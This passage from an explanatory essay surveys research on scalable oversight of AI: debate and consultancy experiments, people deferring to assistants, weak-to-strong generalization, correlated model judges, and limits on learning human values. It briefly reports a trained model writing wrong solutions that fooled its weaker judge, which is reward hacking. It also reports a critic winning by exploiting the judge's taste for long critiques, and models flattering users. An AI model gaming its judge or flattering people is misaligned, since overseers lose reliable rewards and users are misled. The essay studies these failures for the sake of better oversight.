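| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | About 93% |

The figure for people who read the story is an estimate from earlier work that used the same set of questions. The other figures come from Khan and colleagues' own experiments.

The consultant's choice of answer carries no information, just like the report of the coin-tossing helper. Knowing that a debater supports an answer doesn't help either, since each answer always has one debater on its side. The judges' gains must therefore have come from the arguments and quotations. By Fano's inequality, a judge who is right 88% of the time about two equally likely answers must have at least 0.47 bits of information about which is correct. At 60% accuracy, the minimum is 0.03 bits.

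The marked quotations matter because they come from the story itself, whichever debater picked them. Khan and colleagues warn that without this marking, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. When people judged a debate wrongly, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The selection improved arguments for right and wrong answers alike, but a consultancy has no opponent to expose a persuasive argument for the wrong one.

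In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and tested two kinds of gap between debater and judge. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five "closed" tasks, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, nobody had extra material, and usually the only gap was that the judge was a weaker model. A ninth task used images that everyone could see.

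When the article was hidden from the judge, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering alone. Letting the judge read the article worked even better. In the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 did modestly better with debate than alone, and debate made no statistically significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debaters' model.

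Help therefore worked better when the judge lacked a text than when it lacked skill. That makes sense, because a quotation gives the judge part of the missing text, which a judge who can read can use. A weak mathematician can't use a strong one's proof as easily, because checking it may take some of the missing skill.

### When nothing is hidden

More recent experiments with stronger models show more clearly when debate helps a judge who can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. One AI system proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The paper compared this with the same process without a critic, scoring the judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions.

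Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A critic might give an input on which the proposed program fails, which is easier to check than the whole program. Most of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds had no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

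A critic can also mislead the judge, but adding one helped in a 2026 experiment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge and no access to the correct answers during training. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

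In early runs, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for useful explanations. The problems fully determined the correct answers, so the judge's difficulty was in computing them. The critic helped only when the training kept it from exploiting the judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. The debaters had probably learned about these subjects in training, though the experiment hid no text from the judges. It therefore tested a side channel without a tool for checking quotations.

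People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In a separate group that talked to a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The gain from debate was substantial, but it left people only about eight points above chance. They started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people who held a false belief about the subject.

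AI judges started with far more knowledge and showed no consistent gain. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues' human judges gained 16 points, compared with 28 in the story experiment, but the questions, people and debaters differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to marked quotations.

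### People who defer to the machine

Most users of an AI assistant ask it questions and decide whether to believe the answers, without seeing a debate. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people who chatted with an assistant did better than both the assistant and unaided people. The experiment was a form of *sandwiching*, a research method in which people try to match experts by using a model that knows more than they do but less than the experts. The result didn't show that people could recognise the assistant's mistakes.

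Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a simpler explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were significantly less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering what they already knew and trusting the assistant on everything else. In that case both the person and the assistant contribute information, but if later assistants know most of what people know, the person's contribution beyond the assistant's answer, I(V;H|A), will shrink, and so will the team's advantage over the assistant.

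To test this, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people would know little about, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They told 192 people that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each person saw. The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before they talked to the model to 71% afterwards, but they would have got 75% by always accepting its initial answer. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

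In a second experiment, 106 people spent up to about 20 minutes per question checking GPT-4's answers online, which gave them a side channel. The model's answers were again right 75% of the time, and people's final accuracy was about 74%. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they could earn a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people who verified those may have taken them as support for the whole answer.

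Ten other people answered the same questions using only web searches and did about as well, averaging 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI system's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers did harm. But the top scores suggest that the web contained enough evidence to score much higher than 75%, and that the people who saw the AI system's answers mostly failed to find or use it.

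Language models acting as judges can be just as deferential. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where a single adviser argued for the answer it had chosen. The judges were convinced about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges were much better at noticing wrong answers, but slightly more likely to reject right ones.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a related weakness in people. When participants were unsure of an answer, AI systems persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but that protection was limited because participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People have the most to gain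 from an assistant's extra knowledge when they are unsure, but in these experiments that was also when they were least able to tell whether it was misleading them.

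## Combining many noisy judgements

An evaluator can be more accurate than the people it learned from, even without a side channel, because it can pool their judgements. Suppose three accountants judge whether the stock is in the warehouse. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five accountants, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with 25, more than 99.9%.

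Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided that the voters err independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 35% for a majority of three.

The data processing inequality allows these gains, because it limits an evaluator to the information in the whole set of judgements:

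I(V;E) ≤ I(V;H₁,…,Hₙ).

One verdict carries 0.28 bits about the stock, three together carry 0.59, and five carry 0.76. The majority verdict of three accountants carries only 0.52 bits, because it leaves out whether they were unanimous. Unanimous verdicts are right 98% of the time, and two-to-one verdicts only 80%.

### One label for each item

The accountant rated thousands of answers, each only once, so a model that learns from her ratings has to pool them across different answers. This works only if the answers have something in common. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much a learner can gain by pooling.

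In one model of learning from noisy labels, an unknown rule determines the right label for every item, and the learner has a list of N rules that includes it. The learner sees labelled items, but random noise flips each label with some probability η below one half. The learner then picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Consider a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of the items. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, which happens at a rate of

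d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at rate η, the lowest rate possible. If chance flips 20% of the labels, the true rule disagrees with 20% of them and a rule that is wrong about 10% of items disagrees with 26%. With enough labels, the learner can tell those two rates apart. A standard bound on sampling error shows that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

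labels are enough to find a rule that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of items, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With a million candidate rules and 20% of labels flipped at random, about 10,600 labels give the learner a 99% chance of finding a rule that is at least 90% accurate. Such a rule is more accurate than the teacher, whose labels are right 80% of the time. Fewer than 200 labels would be enough if they were all correct, but with 45% flipped, the learner would need 36 times as many as with 20% flipped. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves a similar result for infinite families of rules, as long as the family is not too flexible.

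Each label carries at most 0.28 bits, but picking one rule out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so 10,600 labels are far more than enough. A label on one item is evidence about the others because we assume the list of rules includes the true one. If every pattern of right answers were possible and equally likely, labels on other items would be useless, and the learner could do no better than 80% accuracy.

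The learner can estimate the teacher's error rate, η, without any answers known to be correct, because the lowest disagreement rate among the rules on its list approaches η. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, although Angluin and Laird give a fast method for one important family of rules.

Their guarantee depends on the flips being random. They give an example in which the right label is "yes" for every item. The teacher mislabels one kind of item, which makes up a tenth of the total, 60% of the time, and it mislabels the rest 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A false rule that answers "no" for the first kind and "yes" for the rest disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner selects the false rule, and more labels only make that selection more likely.

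### Chess players and their imitator

A model trained to imitate many people can act like a vote among them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games, without giving them the rules of chess or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players in its training data.

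The gain depended on how the models chose their moves. A perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imitator cannot beat the best player if every player is equally represented in each position, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. But a setting called temperature controls how closely a model follows those frequencies. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which is in effect a majority vote. If 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% scatter across thirty worse ones, a perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, while a low-temperature model plays it almost every time.

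For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, and by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000 players. In common positions, moves varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers add that removing such mistakes is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

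### Weak teachers and strong students

A teacher's mistakes usually depend on the item, as in Angluin and Laird's counterexample. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can still outdo such a teacher. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the result by the *performance gap recovered*,

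PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to what a chain of evaluators has to do.

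Much of this gain probably came through a side channel, the knowledge GPT-4 had already learned from its training text. Burns and colleagues expected the weak labels mainly to elicit that knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. For example, a student that knows the answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest gets about 60% right. If it keeps the answers it knows and follows a teacher that is right on 70% of the others, it reaches 76%.

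Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4's training text included plenty of human-level work, but superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. Future models may also be better at predicting their supervisors' mistakes and could learn to reproduce them, as the human simulator does in the diamond example.

Theorists have since shown that a student can beat its teacher without any such head start. Statisticians divide a model's error into *variance*, which comes from the particular examples it saw, and *bias*, which more examples of the same kind would not remove. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, for a simple kind of network, that when a teacher's error is mostly variance, there is always some student whose error falls faster with scale. Oliveira and Paquette's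 *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds that in a related kind of network, the student's error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. This matches a lower bound from earlier work, so no student of this kind can do fundamentally better. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student gains nothing.

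*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. If the teacher labels only a limited number of examples, the student cannot copy it exactly and so may not learn some of its errors. All three results concern mathematical models far simpler than a language model.

The highest recent score came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a test on pairs of chat replies, with a half-billion-parameter teacher and a four-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

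However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the true answers. This gave them information that someone supervising a superhuman model would lack. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. One promising method estimated how the teacher's error rate varied from example to example, then weighed each label against the student's own prediction. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise.

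### Errors that the judges share

Voting can't remove a mistake that all the voters make. Suppose one report in ten involves an unusual kind of lease that every accountant learned to misread, so they all get those reports wrong. On the remaining reports, each accountant is right eight times in nine, independently of the other accountants. Each is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Accountants voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot |
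|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 90.0% |

More votes would never raise the last figure above 90%. The blind spot also makes agreement much weaker evidence. When five accountants are unanimous, they are wrong about once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but one time in six if they share the blind spot. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to misread the leases too. A few correct answers about them would expose the problem and make it possible to reverse the verdicts on leases, but those answers would have to come from a source other than the accountants.

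Language models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

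where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

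Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, since their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same developer. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some questions were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer might only be a minority opinion. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes, 2.0, on a test of chatbot replies with definite answers.

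Newer models might make more varied errors, but some evidence suggests otherwise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting often failed to pick out the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

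### How many true answers a model judge can replace

Correcting a judge's errors requires some answers whose true marks are known, and people hope that a good judge will keep that number small. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much a judge can reduce it. They consider estimating how often a model is right. Each of the model's answers has a true mark s, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and a mark s̃ from a judge. Experts supply the true marks for n randomly chosen answers, and the judge marks far more.

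Suppose the judge marks 100,000 answers and gives the model 85%. Experts mark 500 of them and find that the judge's average on those is four points too high, so the corrected estimate is 81%. This method is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. A refined version gives the judge's marks less weight when they predict the true marks poorly.

Dorner and colleagues measure the saving by a factor τ. If τ is 3, then 100 expert marks combined with the judge's marks give as precise an estimate as 300 expert marks alone. They prove that, for any unbiased method,

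τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the true marks and the judge's. The proof uses the fact that three unknown numbers describe everything about the two marks: the model's true score, how often the judge recognises a right answer, and how often it recognises a wrong one. A general theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound gives the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of such a number can have. Here that minimum turns out to be exactly the variance of the refined method, so no other unbiased method can beat it.

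The second step covers judges whose marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Dorner and colleagues look for the mixture of mistakes that maximizes ρ². If the judge passes every wrong answer, ρ² is at most 1/9. The best case is a judge whose only mistakes are rejecting right answers, and its ρ² is at most 1/2. So τ is at most 2, and the judge can save at most half of the expert marks, however many answers it marks.

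If a model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and a judge marks 95% of answers correctly, then in the best case the judge rejects the five wrong answers and five right ones. The 90 answers it accepts are all right, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. With the judge's help, about 530 expert marks are then enough to estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 would without it. The judge can't reduce that number further because it makes as many mistakes as the model does.

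A judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Two models answer correctly every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, for true scores of 85% and 95%. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's, so the judge gives the first model 95% and the second 85%. With models like these, correcting the judge's marks reduces the number of expert marks needed by at most a ninth.

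In tests on three benchmarks, the savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the best possible savings factor was often well below two, and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbot replies, the factor came close to two for some models. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks raised the factor slightly, but not above two for frontier models.

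A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A judge that accepts everything correctly judges 95% of the answers from a model that is 95% accurate, yet it does not reduce the number of expert marks needed. On MMLU, a simulated judge with 60% accuracy and random errors ranked the models almost perfectly, while Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, got the order of the top ten badly wrong.

The limit is less strict for a better judge. If the judge makes at least half as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most four, and if it makes at least a tenth as many, the factor is at most 20. Judges can be that good when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with Cole's factors, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The theorem concerns a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how well a judge can mark a particular answer or how much a student can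 learn from its marks.

The theorem also assumes that experts mark a random sample. If people knew that the judge in the 95% example never accepts a wrong answer, they could have experts mark only the rejected answers and save far more than half of the marking. Dorner and colleagues tested a milder version by correcting the judge separately within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate. Knowing those rates reliably in advance would be extra evidence that the theorem's unbiased methods don't have.

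Pooling judgements can also help measure a model's accuracy when no single expert could identify the correct answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives the example of a cardiologist who can rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Suppose each question has five options, an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random, and the model's answer is the excluded option 10% of the time. A wrong answer has a one in four chance of being excluded, so the model must be wrong 40% of the time. In this case, estimating the model's accuracy equally precisely takes about six times as many labels that rule out one option as labels that give the correct answer.

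## Human values, where the limit binds

Pooling the verdicts of more accountants can show whether the stock is in the warehouse, but not whether the founder of the smaller company wants to sell. Suppose he relies on a chain of models to judge competing merger offers for him. The target V is now whether he would want to accept a given offer, and he is the base evaluator.

The sceptic's premises fit this case much better. Two founders could read the same forty reports and the same offer and want different things, so the item does not determine V. Side channels also help less. A clerk can count stock without asking anyone, but what the founder wants shows only in what he says, chooses and does. A model that has read about thousands of other founders can estimate the odds. If 70% of founders in his position would accept, the model can be right 70% of the time without any evidence from him. But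 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain, and only evidence about this founder can reduce that uncertainty.

That evidence includes not only ratings but also his letters, his past sales and how he treated his staff in a bad year. So the sceptic has a good case that, for values, no chain can learn more about what this man wants than he has revealed, apart from what is generally true of people like him.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) builds this division into a toy problem. An agent chooses between several options, each with an unknown chance of producing a certain outcome, which a person wants to an unknown degree. The agent learns about the outcomes by trying the options, but it learns what the person wants only by asking, and it loses a point for each question. It never sees its own reward. With unlimited trials, the agent would learn how every option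 tends to turn out but nothing about which outcomes the person prefers.

### Ten bits of values and three bits of feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a minimum error rate from an information-theoretic limit. In Cao's model, a person's values V shape an inner judgement H, which the person expresses as feedback Y, giving the chain V → H → Y. Each link has a capacity, which is the most information about its input that can reach its output. By the data processing inequality, the feedback carries at most C bits about the values, where C is the smaller of the two capacities.

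Fano's inequality turns the missing bits into errors. If there are M equally likely value profiles and each calls for a different action, the probability P of choosing the wrong action satisfies

P ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

Suppose the founder's values consist of ten yes-or-no priorities, such as keeping the factory open or keeping the family name on the door. That makes 1,024 possible profiles, or 10 bits. If his feedback carries 3 bits, the error rate in identifying his profile is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts a choice between two options at no more than 1 bit, and a choice with a rating of its strength at about 1 to 2 bits. The founder might therefore convey 3 bits by comparing a few pairs of offers.

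As with the false ledger entry, the actual error rate can be far above the minimum. Three plain answers, each about a different priority, would leave 128 possible profiles, and a guess among those is wrong 99% of the time.

By the same formula, the feedback must carry at least 8 bits to get the error rate down to 10% with 1,024 profiles, and about 17 bits with a million. Cao concludes that when capacity and the number of profiles are fixed, "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". Cao also suggests that once a model has learned all that the feedback can convey about values, further training fits the quirks of the feedback. That could help explain why models flatter their users.

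### Many answers from one person

The claim about labels depends on how Cao defines the task. The learner receives only one piece of feedback about a target before it has to act, so the number of labels doesn't appear in the bound. Cao considers a dataset of m labels for a different result, but there each label comes with its own freshly drawn values. The labels can then carry up to mC bits in total, with at most C bits about each of the m targets.

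If a thousand founders each give 3 bits of feedback about their own unrelated wishes, those 3,000 bits help with the next founder only by improving the estimate of what founders usually want. Cao's conclusion is right for a service that gets feedback from each customer once.

The formula fails when the same values lie behind many answers. With k messages from one founder, C must be replaced by the information in all of them together, I(V;Y₁,…,Yₖ), which can be as high as kC, up to the full 10 bits. Suppose each message reveals three more of his priorities. After three messages, one priority is still unknown and a guess at the full profile is right half the time, but the fourth message reveals the last priority.

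Noisy answers can also identify the whole profile if there are enough of them. Suppose each answer concerns one of the ten priorities and is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One answer per priority gives the right profile only 11% of the time. With 25 answers per priority, 250 in all, a majority vote on each priority gives the right profile 99.6% of the time. The 25 questions have to approach the priority in different ways, because he would remember his answer to a repeated question.

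Personalisation research often assumes that one person's answers have this kind of common source. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) asks a user with a fixed profile several questions, and assumes that users fall into a limited number of hidden types. As with the accountant's labels, answers about old offers help with new ones only if the old and new offers have something in common. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) formalises this with an "alignment dimension", roughly the largest number of pairs for which every possible pattern of preferences could occur. If the dimension is infinite, no finite number of labels is enough.

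How fast the answers add up depends on how closely the person looks. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of choosing one option over another as

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after full consideration, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a liking for confident prose. When attention is low, finding out which of two options is better takes a number of labels proportional to 1/(β²Δ²). At a tenth of the attention, it takes a hundred times as many labels, and if β is zero, no number is enough.

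### The human-bounded intelligence theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez argues for a floor that survives unlimited data. His theorem compares two ways to score a predictor, by its true error and by how badly it fits the human signals, and it has three main assumptions:

1. All information about the target that is available in training comes through the human signals.
2. With enough data, training finds a predictor that fits the human signals as well as possible.
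3. Every predictor that fits the human signals best has a true error above the lowest achievable one, by at least some amount γ greater than zero.

The conclusion is that the trained predictor's true error stays at least γ above the lowest achievable error. This follows from the second assumption, that training ends at a predictor that fits the human signals best, and the third, that any such predictor has at least this much excess error. The proof doesn't use the first assumption, only these two and some technical conditions.

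The third assumption therefore already contains the gap that the theorem derives. That gap depends on whether human signals favour the wrong predictor, which varies from case to case. When random noise flips 20% of the labels in Angluin and Laird's setting, every label loses information, but the true rule still fits the labels best. So γ is zero and there is no floor, although Rodriguez Dominguez lists random labelling noise as one of the floor's three sources.

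He also derives floors in six mathematical frameworks, but he overstates the one for reinforcement learning from human feedback. He treats people's ratings as the true value of a policy plus a bias, and concludes that any bias that differs between policies makes training choose a worse one. Suppose two policies have true values of 1 and 2, and a rater who exaggerates gives them 2 and 4. The biases are 1 and 2, but the better policy still gets the higher rating.

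The causal version, which has more substance, assumes that for some items, people would give the same labels whichever of two answers was true. So a learner that has only the items and labels can't tell which answer is right, and its error on those items can be as high as the probability of the less likely answer. For example, if the founder politely praises every offer, you can't tell from his praise which ones he likes.

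The experiments are weak evidence for a limit on information. The clearest one used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Rodriguez Dominguez took pairs of solutions from a language model, one right and one wrong, and measured how often different scores favoured the right one. The human-only score did so 69.6% of the time. An equal mixture of that score and an answer key did so 98.3% of the time. The key alone necessarily reached 100%, because a solution was defined as right if it matched the key.

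But the answers to mathematics problems follow from the questions, just as Cole's factors follow from his number. H(V|X) is therefore zero, and anyone who did the arithmetic could have picked the right solution without an answer key. The human-only score was lower for lack of computation, so the 30-point gap is not evidence of a shortage of Shannon information. The same is true of the theorem's own set-up, which defines the target as a fixed function of the input.

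In a different experiment, closer to human values, three models learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. They were right 40% to 44% of the time with human labels alone, and 44% to 47% with a second language model's score mixed in. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so these results can't show where a floor lies.

### Different values, same behaviour

A stronger argument for a lasting gap concerns bias. Suppose the founder turns down £10 million from a buyer who would close the factory and accepts £8 million from one who would keep it open. Three different explanations predict this choice. He may care about the jobs and have chosen well, he may care only about money and have misread the first offer, or he may want the factory closed and always pick the option that is worst by his own standards.

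More choices need not separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observed behaviour π satisfies

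p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that plans in exactly the opposite way. Someone who started with equal odds on an explanation and its reverse would get zero bits from the behaviour about which was right, however long they watched.

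Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior would not reveal what he wants. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so it adds almost nothing to the length. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be, such as "he wants to do exactly what he does, and does it". A sensible explanation needs much more detail because it has to specify each of his biases, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, and program lengths depend somewhat on the programming language.

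They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives. A language model could learn them from human writing, so the possibility that a founder wants the reverse of everything he pursues is not much of a practical worry. Cases where people disagree are harder. If the founder refuses to sell to an old rival at any price, his friends may call it loyalty to his staff, and his bankers may call it spite that he would regret.

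Several reward functions can fit unlimited data, even when the observer knows exactly how a person makes mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones remain for different kinds of data. The ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data recommends the same action, which is often the case.

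Choices can leave a person's values ambiguous, and this ambiguity can become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose expanding a company has an even chance of leading to rapid growth or a quiet life. One founder values growth at 10 and quiet at 0, while another values growth at 0 and quiet at 10. Expansion is worth 5 to both, so they make the same choices about it. Then a new partner raises the chance of growth to 90%. Expansion is now worth 9 to the first founder and 1 to the second, but an observer couldn't have told them apart by their earlier choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from such choices can be wrong by any amount wherever the odds have changed.

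Skalse and colleagues also show that a person's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. For example, a person might pick the better of two options 73% of the time when it is slightly better and 88% of the time when the gap is twice as large. Someone who never errs reveals only the order of their preferences, which wouldn't show whether the founder would take his second choice for certain over an even gamble between his first and third. But measuring the strength of a preference this way requires the right formula for the errors, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to follow one perfectly.

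### Evidence of a different kind

If more of the same data doesn't help, a different kind may. Suppose half of the new ventures the founder funds succeed, but he remembers 40% of his failures as successes, so he believes he succeeds 70% of the time. An observer sees which ventures he chooses but not how they turn out. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that in their model he behaves exactly like a founder who remembers accurately in a market where 70% of ventures succeed. No method based on his choices alone can tell the two apart better than guessing, however long the observer watches.

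An observer whose market records showed that only half of such ventures succeed could rule out the second explanation. A side channel about the world can therefore help separate what someone wants from what he wrongly believes, even though it contains no information about his wants.

Biechy and colleagues suggest an experiment in which the observer makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up. A user with confirmation bias, who discounts failures more the more confident he is, keeps choosing it if he was confident enough at the start. With enough consecutive failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as he likes. The test doesn't work for every bias. If a user sometimes mistakes successes for failures but never the reverse, he sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user does. The test also requires deliberately making things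 go wrong for someone, and few founders would welcome that.

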